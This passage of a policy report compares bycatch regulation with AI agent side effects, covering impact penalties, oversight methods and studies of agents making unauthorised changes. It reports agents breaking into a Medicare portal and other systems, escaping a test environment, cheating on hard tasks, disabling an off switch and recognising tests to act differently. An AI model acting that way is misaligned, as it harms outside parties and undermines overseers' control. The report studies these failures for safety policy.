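Qᵢ(action) is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i after taking the action, and Qᵢ(nothing) is the most it could expect after doing nothing for one step. λ has the same role as β. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

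The auxiliary goals don't have to involve vases. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in their tests. The grid example suggests why. Suppose each auxiliary goal gives every state a random value, and the robot is patient enough to care only about the best state it can reach. For 8 goals in 17, that state has an unbroken vase, so breaking the vase makes the goal harder to achieve. The chance that breaking it makes none of five such goals harder to achieve is (9/17)⁵, about 4 per cent.

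### Compared with what?

A penalty for change needs a baseline to measure change against, and a poorly chosen baseline can make the agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines in tests that include two conveyor belts, one carrying sushi to a hungry diner and the other carrying a vase that breaks if it reaches the end.

| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | What the agent may do |
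|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How things were when it began | Take the sushi off the belt so that the diner can't eat it |
| Inaction | How things would be if it had never acted | Rescue the vase, collect the reward, then put the vase back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | How things would be if it had skipped only its latest action | Spill coffee in a car it is driving, because the car would have crashed anyway if it had done nothing |

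If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for every irreversible change, including those that people make. Eating is irreversible, so in the sushi test the agent prevents people from eating. Relative reachability with this baseline scored 0 on that test, where 1 is the best possible behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

The inaction baseline avoids this, because the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it gives the agent a reason to undo its own good work. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. After collecting its reward for the rescue, the agent can end the penalty by letting the vase break. Penalties that led to this behavior scored 0, compared with 0.98 for no penalty.

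The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for each action once, when it takes the action, so undoing the action later does not reduce the penalty. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase doesn't break for several steps, and by then the broken vase is part of the baseline. The agent therefore has to predict what would happen after its action and after doing nothing, and compare the two. This worked in the conveyor-belt tests. The coffee example is harder to fix, because doing nothing is not a safe default for the driver of a moving car. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better baseline, but a designer would need a different baseline for each kind of task.

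Researchers also have to decide whether to penalize an agent for gaining options as well as for losing them. An agent that disables its off switch gains options, so a penalty for losses alone gives it no reason to leave the switch intact. Attainable utility preservation penalizes both. In five test grids, Turner and colleagues found that it completed the task without side effects where that was possible and left the off switch alone. Relative reachability in its original form failed two of the tests. But the successful agent had a perfect model of the grid and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error, without such a model, disabled the switch. Penalizing gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

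None of these penalties distinguishes good changes from bad ones. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, built test grids based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. In a grid with nobody to rescue, a side-effect penalty based on random goals raised the share of vats left whole from 4 to more than 99 per cent. In a similar grid with a person trapped in a vat, the agent without the penalty had a rescue rate of 99 per cent, but only by accident, because it smashed whatever stood in its way. The same penalty cut that rate to 0.3 per cent.

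Tong and colleagues then added a reward for improving the other person's situation, which the agent judged by imagining itself in that person's place. The rescue rate rose to 99.8 per cent, and the agent still spared nearly all the vats when nobody needed help. This worked because the agent could fall into a vat itself and learn from experience that being stuck was bad. A program that edits files has no such experience of most of the harm it could do.

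### Do language-model agents exceed their instructions?

Today's agents mostly run on large language models and work with email, calendars and code. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents change things without permission. For each of 201 office tasks, the researchers listed every change the user had authorised. They replayed the agent's actions and counted any other change as a side effect. For example, if a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, cancelling the whole series is a side effect.

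Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, attempted each task once. Of the 2,211 runs, 15.2 per cent included at least one unauthorised change. The rate ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and had little to do with how well the models did the tasks. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both completed about 88 per cent of tasks, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in three times as many runs.

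More than half of the runs with side effects came from 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to forward a colleague's email, but two emails fit the description. The agents had instructions to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking 39 per cent of the time.

The study also reports unauthorised changes in 12.8 per cent of successful runs. This figure overstates the problem for clear requests, because ambiguous tasks counted as successes whatever the agent did. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the rate was 4.1 per cent, which is still a lot for an assistant that handles hundreds of requests a week. The study didn't measure how serious the changes were, but about half of the runs with side effects included one that people outside the organisation could see, such as a misdirected email.

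### Favours that break another team's software

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested whether a penalty can reduce this kind of harm. Two agents share a small code repository, and each can edit only its own files. An agent that needs a change to the other's file is supposed to ask a reviewer, which approves only harmless changes. After two practice tasks, the reviewer stops working. The file's owner can still make the change, which the researchers call a favour, although its instructions don't tell it to help and it gains nothing by helping.

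Some of the tasks are designed so that the obvious way to do the favour breaks software belonging to a third team that isn't there to object, but a harmless way always exists. To detect harm, the researchers ran the absent team's tests, then undid the favour and checked whether any failures disappeared.

Across four models, agents did at least one favour in 59 per cent of runs, and 44 per cent of the favours on trap tasks did harm. When the practice tasks contained no traps, 75 per cent of Gemini-3.7-Flash's favours on trap tasks were harmful, compared with none of Claude-Sonnet-5.5's.

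The researchers then tried three remedies on GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, with 200 trap tasks for each. One penalized the model for harming the absent team. The other two were automatic reports after each task. If anything had broken, the basic report listed the files edited in the last round, and the detailed report identified the exact change responsible. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

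| Remedy | Favours | Harmful favours | Harmless favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 155 (77.5% of tasks) | 68 (43.9% of favours) | 87 |
| Penalty for harm | 141 (70.5%) | 34 (24.1%) | 107 |
| Basic report | 165 (82.5%) | 42 (25.5%) | 123 |
| Detailed report | 174 (87.0%) | 36 (20.7%) | 138 |

Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the penalty made cooperation safer partly by reducing it. Total favours did fall, but harmless ones rose from 87 to 107, so agents must often have switched to a safer way of helping. The detailed report led to the smallest share of harmful favours but not the smallest number, just as a fishing fleet can lower its bycatch rate without killing fewer birds. Agents did 34 harmful favours under the penalty and 36 with the detailed report, a difference too small to mean much. The stronger argument for the detailed report is that agents did 31 more harmless favours with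 it than under the penalty.

However, the reports arrive only after something has broken, so the absent team has to suffer some damage before the agents can learn from it. This may be acceptable for a failed software test that somebody can fix in minutes, but not for a deleted database.

In a separate experiment, the researchers told agents to edit only what their own task required. This ended favours completely, but agents that depended on someone else's file couldn't finish their work. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer worked much less well, because owners read the requests in a shared channel and volunteered. The harmful share stayed at 44 per cent.

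### How cautious should an agent be?

The weight of an impact penalty, β or λ, is hard to set. If it is too small, the agent ignores the penalty, and if it is too large, the agent does nothing useful. In Turner and colleagues' tests, agents with a λ above 1 never reached the goal.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ while the agent works. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of harm, α, and a safe fallback action. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score each action the agent is considering. The penalty is the sum of the differences between their scores for that action and their scores for the fallback. The agent takes the action with the highest value after subtracting λ times the penalty. The system then checks whether the action did harm and updates λ:

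new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

Harm is 1 if something went wrong and 0 if nothing did, and η sets how much λ changes after each action. With η at 0.3 and a target of 10 per cent, λ rises by 0.27 after a harmful action and falls by 0.03 after a harmless one. Nine harmless actions cancel out one harmful one, so λ keeps rising if more than one action in ten does harm. Once λ is high enough, the agent always chooses the fallback.

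This gives a mathematical guarantee that the long-run rate of harm won't exceed the target, even if someone deliberately chooses the hardest possible situations. In the short run, the rate can exceed the target by up to

((λ_safe − λ_start) ÷ η + 1) ÷ number of actions

where λ_safe is the level at which the agent always falls back. If that level is 3 and λ starts at zero, the possible excess is 11 percentage points after 100 actions and about 1 point after 1,000.

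Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions of varying thoroughness for each problem. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. The scores came from ten reviews by a weaker model, each with access to only four randomly chosen project files. With a target of 10 per cent, the system accepted a flawed solution 9.7 per cent of the time. In a text adventure game with the same target, the agent committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 10.9 per cent.

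The method controlled the rate of harm well, but the trade-off in the software test was poor. Always choosing the least thorough solution, which never contained a planted flaw, solved 12.0 per cent of the problems. The 10 per cent target raised this to 15.3 per cent, which meant about ten more problems solved but also 29 flawed solutions. The trade-off was better in the game, where a target of 15 per cent reduced violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent and the agent earned about as much reward as before.

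Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. A guarantee about the average rate doesn't help if the first failure is catastrophic. The method also requires somebody to notice the harm, although a weaker form of the guarantee still holds if reports are late or unreliable.

### Teaching agents what their tools do

Another approach is to tell agents which actions are dangerous. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels every tool in a simulated office by its effect. Some tools only calculate or read. Others make changes that a user can correct later, such as moving a meeting. The rest are labeled "destructive" because nobody can undo what they do. The tool for sending email is in this group, since the recipient may already have read the message. An agent must get the user's confirmation before it uses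 a destructive tool.

The researchers used these labels to generate correct examples and trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on them. Before training, it took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks. After training, it took none, and its success rate rose from 53 to 99 per cent. On a harder set of office tasks, violations of the safety rules fell from 0.15 per task to 0.003.

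The caution didn't carry over to new tools. In an online shop that was not part of the training, a version trained on cleaner data completed more tasks than the original model, but it made 24 unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds in 547 tasks, compared with the original's 7. The model seems to have learned to ask before using particular office tools rather than before doing anything irreversible. It had never seen the labels, which the researchers used only to prepare and check the examples. When they added the labels to the tool descriptions and varied the tools' names, the number of unconfirmed actions fell only to 19, a drop that could be due to chance. Another version, trained to recognise when no available tool fits the request, took 64 unconfirmed actions. A larger model might generalise better, but these results are a good reason to test an agent's caution on tools it has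 never used.

### Can anyone describe the world well enough?

The main objection to impact penalties is that they work only in a world that somebody can describe and observe. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that the penalties suit grids but not the open-ended settings where advanced agents work. Krakovna and colleagues partly agree. They say exact relative reachability is impractical beyond simple grids because it compares every pair of states. A world with only 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states and about a billion billion pairs of states.

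Attainable utility preservation doesn't require comparing every pair of states, but the agent still has to predict how each action would affect its auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues speculated, but did not test, that a few goals related to the task would be enough when the agent can't see its whole environment.

The newer methods avoid the problem by describing much less. The office study needs only a list of permitted changes, which is feasible because software records every change an agent makes. Overman and Bayati's method needs scores and a way to recognise harm, but no map of possible states. This is progress, but the newer methods mostly require somebody to say in advance what counts as harm, which is the difficulty Amodei and colleagues wanted to avoid. The early penalties needed no list of things to protect, though they did require a detailed model of the world. The penalty for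 harmful favours worked because the absent team had tests. Choudhury and colleagues point out that, in practice, designers may not know everyone who could be affected or may have no tests that cover those people's interests.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) presents a method that describes an agent's situation using only a few yes-or-no facts chosen by an engineer, such as whether the agent is in a protected folder and whether an irreversible action has taken place. From records of past runs, the method estimates how each type of action changes those facts. It then calculates the risk of irreversible harm during a task, assuming the agent always takes the most dangerous action allowed and the true odds are the worst the records can support. If the risk is too high, the method forbids more actions.

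Because the calculation already assumes the worst about the agent, a company can switch to a new model without redoing the calculation. In tests with seven different agents, six of them based on language models, the filter allowed no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate of unsafe outcomes could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. When the records contain too little information about an action, the method assumes the worst. Omissions in the engineer's description are more dangerous, because the guarantee no longer holds if the engineer leaves out a possible result of an action. And if none of the chosen facts concerns the vase, the agent can break it without the filter registering any harm.

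Osogami proposes instead to limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of a certain length carry very little risk, regulators could allow slightly longer ones. Nobody would have to describe the world, because an agent's actions are easy to record. But the proposal assumes that developers can identify and remove harmful single actions beforehand. Forwarding an email is a single action, and whether it does harm depends on the email and who receives it. Osogami is mainly concerned with extinction and global catastrophe, where long sequences of actions may matter more than single mistakes.

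A more serious worry is that a very capable agent will exploit whatever the description leaves out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed goal defined by outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. To prevent this through the goal alone, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what people value. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces useful results.

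It is unclear whether the proof covers impact penalties. The proof assumes that the goal contains no information about the agent's surroundings beyond what the designer's preferences reveal. Two such penalties, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, depend on what the agent can still do in its actual surroundings, so what the agent is penalized for would change as it learned more about the world.

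## Which lessons carry over to capable AI agents, and which do not?

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

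The break-in was a means to an end, much as chasing dolphins is for a tuna crew. But the trouble it caused Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not help the agent complete its task, so that harm was incidental.

The lessons apply differently to the company and the agent. Like a fishing company, OpenAI sells a product while outsiders bear some of the harm, and it has money and customers to lose, so the first section's condition, C < (p × F) + S + H, applies to it directly. The agent has no bank account and no reason of its own to fear a fine. Its priorities depend on its training, so its developer can partly design them, which nobody could do with a tuna captain's.

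The table pairs each remedy from the animal cases with its closest counterpart for AI.

| Remedy for animals | Counterpart for AI | Acts on | Weakest point of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gear modification | Restricted permissions | Agent | The agent may look for a way round |
| A price on each death | Impact penalty | Agent | Somebody has to define and detect the harm |
| Hard cap | Fixed budget of actions | Agent | The budget counts actions, not harm |
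| Observers and cameras | Activity logs and outside evaluators | Both | The developer controls the records |
| Prosecution for dead birds | Developer liability | Developer | No company can pay for a catastrophe |
| Import rules | Conditions for releasing a model | Developer | The harm may happen before release |

### Permissions and badly fitted nets

An agent with no internet connection can't break into a website, whatever its aims. Restricting an agent's permissions has the same appeal as a turtle excluder, since it should work even if the agent gives no weight to the harm. But the restrictions have to be set up correctly, just as an excluder's webbing must not be left slack. In July 2026 OpenAI said its agents had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later admitted that its own models had escaped from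 a closed test environment. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes that had left agents with online access.

Unlike anything in a shrimp net, however, an AI agent can search for faults. Suppose one in 1,000 possible routes out of a test environment is open by mistake. An agent that tries ten routes at random has about a 1 per cent chance of getting out, and one that tries 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance. A capable agent would also do better than random guessing. A rate of faults that inspectors can tolerate in a fishing fleet may therefore be far too high for a test environment.

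The companies also blamed tasks that were too difficult or even impossible for driving agents to "cheat". This problem is easier to fix. An agent rewarded only for finishing loses the whole reward if it admits defeat. A developer can lower C, the cost of avoiding harm, by giving the agent credit for reporting that it can't do the task by permitted means.

### Prices and budgets

An impact penalty works like a charge for causing harm, and in some ways it is better than any charge used in a fishery. During training, the designer can make p close to 1 for any harm that the software recognises, and can set F as high as necessary without going to court. But the harm is hard to define, as the previous section described. A penalty for detected harm also does nothing to prevent undetected harm, and it can reward concealment, as the fines for dead birds in Arkansas apparently did.

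A fixed budget of actions, like a limit on the number of fishing hooks, restricts activity without directly capping harm. A Dolphin Mortality Limit runs out faster for a careless captain than for a careful one. Osogami's proposed limit on consecutive actions runs out at the same speed for careless and careful agents, so it gives them no reason to take care. Its advantage is that anyone with the logs can count actions, while people may argue for months about what counts as harm.

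Software can also be copied, unlike fishing boats. If each agent may take 1,000 steps without human involvement, ten copies can take 10,000, and each can leave notes for the next. Osogami raises a similar objection to limiting the computing power an agent uses while it works, because agents can store results for later or coordinate with one another. The objection seems to apply to his own proposal too, unless regulators count the steps of all the agents on a job together.

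### Nine agents and no one in charge of safety

Teams of agents have a problem like that of a shared bycatch limit. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even with no false alarms, catching the required 27 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide how many cases to miss.

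The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on a different task.

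Agents in teams mostly kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to notice that it would miss patients with sepsis, or to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Once the researchers allowed for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence, though not proof, that diffused responsibility caused most of the gap, because nobody assigned the behaviours at random and another AI model identified them from the transcripts. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

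The researchers tried having agents review one another's work, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety, and telling programmers to take any concerns to the manager. None of these remedies consistently closed the gap. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the score by 26 points over an ordinary team. When the manager also wrote a document of safety requirements, the gain was 32 points.

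The industry leaders who acted for Alaska's whole longline fleet are only a partial parallel, because they had a valuable fishery to lose, whereas the safety lead had only an instruction. An agent that protects patients because it was told to is not indifferent in this report's sense. The remedy might fail with an indifferent agent, which could accept the title of safety lead and carry on as before. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so it is unclear whether the result holds for other companies' agents.

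### Logs that nobody had read

A developer can record every command an agent runs, which is far more than an observer can see from the deck of a ship. OpenAI evidently had a record of the Medicare breach, because it found the incident by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". But its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, and the company took another 29 days to email Services Australia.

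The government was slow as well. OpenAI emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message the next day during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI explained that it had wanted to finish investigating first (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*). It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

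So a complete log raises p only if somebody reads it and tells the people affected. New Zealand's camera trial had a similar limit, since reviewers watched only about one set in six. Software can help because it can read logs much faster than a person can watch video, but it can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in an automated safety filter covering chemical and biological weapons, which the company had not noticed at the time.

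Developers also hold the logs, so outsiders may have to rely on traces left elsewhere. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes another trace, a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that showed agents requesting a single news page tens of thousands of times.

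These traces resemble the fishing hooks that researchers find around albatross nests. Marking hooks made it possible to identify the vessel, and requiring agents to identify themselves to the websites they visit might make it possible to identify their developers. This rule would work best for accidents, because an agent trying to hide could fail to identify itself.

OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). The company said it had kept quiet because the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That is a weak reason, because a fishing captain could use it to leave every dolphin death after the first unreported. OpenAI's better point was that the industry has no standard for disclosure, and it promised to publish its own framework. By mid-October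 it had published 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

### What is one incident?

Dolphin deaths are easy to count, but it is hard to say whether the wiki episode was one incident or 17,000. Without an agreed definition of an incident, nobody can calculate the equivalent of a bycatch rate for AI agents or tell whether a remedy has reduced it. The right denominator is also unclear, because a count of tasks would give a ten-second calendar request the same weight as a week of programming.

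Existing counts of AI agent incidents depend heavily on what developers choose to publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue compiled by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, includes 24 incidents taken from public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. Similarly, New Zealand's reported dolphin captures rose nearly sevenfold once boats had cameras, probably because more of the captures were reported.

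Ranking developers by how much misbehaviour they disclose would punish the most open ones. Observers on tuna boats avoid this problem because they sail on every large vessel and use the same form. An equivalent for AI would require every developer to search its logs for the same kinds of event and report what it found and how many runs it searched.

### Observers by invitation

Observers board tuna boats under a treaty, and a captain who refuses one can't legally set nets around dolphins. Outside evaluators of AI agents, by contrast, generally need the developer's consent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which had agreed to take part.

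Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe how limited such access can be. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto or redact their review, though it removed nothing. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

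Access has since improved. From October 2026, six METR staff had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, along with company computers and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. But Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential facts, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

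Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, and one a fishery would rarely have, because publishing the number of dolphins it killed wouldn't help others kill more. METR could also publish its main conclusions and say which of them rested on redacted evidence, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust. A government inspector with a legal right of access could see the same evidence without publishing it, and could return the next year without relying on the company's goodwill.

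### Could the victims sue?

AI developers seem better suited to liability than oil companies by two of Shavell's four tests. They know much more about their models than officials do, and the remedy is seldom as obvious as putting a net over an oil pit. Their victims are also often people or organisations, who can sue on their own behalf.

Those victims still have to notice the harm and know who caused it. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach from an OpenAI email that its staff first saw 84 days after the breach. If OpenAI had said nothing, the agency might never have found out. A developer that expects to pay for every harm it discloses has a reason to disclose less. Liability would therefore work better if it reduced the penalty for harms reported promptly and made it much larger for harms concealed.

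Companies' limited ability to pay is a more serious obstacle to liability. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion a year. A company indifferent to harming others would therefore refuse to spend $2 billion a year on a safeguard that removed the risk. Liability could still work well for broken databases and leaked files, but it can't give a company enough reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over. Courts would also be of little use after a disaster that killed most of the people who might sue.

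The bird cases also show that a law requiring intent can miss incidental harm. A ban on deliberate killing doesn't reach the owner of an oil pit, and a law against deliberate intrusion might not reach a developer whose agent breaks into somebody's server, because the developer almost never intends the break-in. After Claude models had hacked outsiders, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that a configuration mistake explained the incidents better than any fault in the models' aims. It later walked the letter back, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Under strict liability, the cause would make no difference to the victim's claim. Under a negligence rule, the parties would argue about whether a careful company could have made the same mistake.

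Strict liability can be unfair to a developer when a customer has given the agent far too much access or told it to ignore warnings. The customer is then more like the skipper of a fishing boat, and the developer more like the firm that made the net, so it is unclear which of them the law should regulate.

### A weak rule in the wrong place

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a rule aimed only at the firm that adapts an AI model can make the finished product less safe. In this setup, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model and chooses how safe to make it. A specialist firm then adapts it for a use such as medical screening and can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

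A simple case shows how the rule backfires. Suppose each unit of safety brings in 2 units of revenue, which the firms split equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The split is fixed here, but in the full model the firms bargain over it.

| Legal minimum | Safety added by developer | Safety of finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
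| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 for the specialist's product only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 for the developer's model and 1.2 for the specialist's product | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With no rule, the finished product has a safety level of 1.0. A legal minimum of 0.8 for the specialist makes the product less safe, even though the product already exceeded that level, because the developer can now add nothing and leave all the safety work to the specialist. The developer's profit rises and the specialist's falls by nearly four fifths. With a suitable minimum for each firm, the product is safer than with no rule and both firms earn more. Each firm gains from the other's extra safety, but neither would have added as much without the rule.

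The model assumes that nobody breaks the rules and that safer products earn more. The second assumption is doubtful for side effects, because the people harmed are often not the ones paying. A company that buys an agent to research medical spending may never learn that the agent broke into a server. Even so, the result is a good reason against regulating only the businesses that use AI agents. US turtle rules had a similar weakness when inspectors checked shrimpers' nets while net shops sold turtle excluders with slack webbing.

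### Release rules can come too late

A release rule could require a developer to pass certain tests before it sells a model. Like an import ban, it would threaten the developer with losing a market, a much bigger punishment than most fines. It could also apply to foreign developers that want to sell in the country.

But the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was not on sale. Information Age describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent the breach. The dolphin-safe label suggests a better design, because it depends on how the crew caught the tuna and not on what is in the can. A release rule could likewise depend on how the developer ran its agents during training and testing, and on whether it promptly reported any harm.

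The companies that would have to obey such rules are also helping to write them. Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would have replaced significant parts of state AI law with federal rules, and critics said it would have made blocking a dangerous model extremely hard for the government. Nathan Calvin, one of those critics, also complained that Anthropic's compliance framework put no binding limits on the company's internal use of models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled the bill better but defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

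Industries sometimes help to reduce the harm they cause. Captains invented backdown, and longline companies helped choose the devices tested in Alaska. Amodei makes a similar case for a "race to the top", in which a leading company raises standards for everyone by showing that responsible development is possible. He says several of Anthropic's safety measures, including strong safeguards against biological weapons, were commercially costly. If so, the company is not simply indifferent. But observers in Alaska could count the birds before and after the industry's remedy, while AI companies are asking for influence over the rules before anybody has measured the harm from AI in a comparable way.

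In Australia, the breach has strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027.

### What if the agent is cleverer than the inspector?

In the animal cases, governments were stronger than the people they regulated, at least when they chose to use their power. A tuna captain might deceive one observer, but he couldn't outthink the whole inspection system or copy himself. The vaquita shows what can happen when authorities lose that advantage, even to poachers with small boats and ordinary human abilities.

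Overseers also have some advantages with software. A developer can put an agent through the same situation thousands of times before releasing it, which nobody could do with a tuna captain. The developer can also correct every copy at once, whereas officials had to train captains one by one. But copies share their faults. A minority of tuna captains caused much of the harm to dolphins, so helping or removing the worst few could greatly reduce it. If every copy of a model has the same dangerous flaw, removing a few copies won't solve the problem.

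Tests also lose much of their value if the agent behaves differently when it recognises one. METR (2026) warned of this in a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Similarly, some longliners apparently set their hooks at night mainly when an observer was aboard. Researchers could check on those crews independently by satellite, but an agent better than its overseers at finding weaknesses in software might be able to interfere with the independent check as well.

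Dolphin deaths fell largely because captains and crews became better at their jobs, but greater skill may make an AI agent more harmful. Marklund and colleagues argue that a catastrophe from advanced AI would come from competence. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it might cause a few minor problems, but it would need considerable ability even to get a change accepted. Suppose its reward depends on the number of power cuts and on passing regular simulation tests. A weak agent could do little with any flaw in that reward, while a very capable one might score well in a way that no engineer had imagined, with disastrous results for the people who use the grid. Training this agent to do its task better would make it more dangerous unless its aims improved too.

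If an agent can reliably escape detection, p in the first section's sum falls to zero and the size of the penalty no longer matters. Lost sales don't matter either, because buyers can't object to harm they never hear about. That leaves C and H. A developer could change C by making the harmless way of doing a task the easiest one, as streamer lines did by saving bait. It could also try to change H by training the agent to count harm to others as a loss in itself.

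The fisheries offer no good precedent for the second approach, because goodwill explained little there. The Scottish crofters who mowed late for corncrakes without payment come closer, but nobody had designed their values. AI developers can at least try to design an agent's values, and today's models give some grounds for hope. Srinivasan and colleagues' single agents accepted higher costs to catch more sepsis cases, though they faced no fine for missing any. It is unclear whether a much more capable agent would show the same concern under much stronger pressure to finish a task. In its risk report, Anthropic calls its safeguards "likely" to prevent catastrophe from misalignment it knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model has unintended aims that are both pervasive and unknown.

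The remaining option is to limit agents' capabilities, or what they control, before they outmatch their overseers. A ban on connecting agents to an electricity grid, like South Georgia's closed season, would be easier to check than a rule that they must run the grid safely. But it would also rule out any good the agents might have done there, such as preventing power cuts.

Such a limit has to apply to competitors too. Strict US dolphin rules became much less effective when vessels moved to foreign flags. A developer that holds back alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't. One of Calvin's complaints about Anthropic is that it dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defends this change too on grounds of flexibility. Whether or not he is right, the change suggests that even a company that says it worries about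 catastrophe can't be relied on to stop while others continue.

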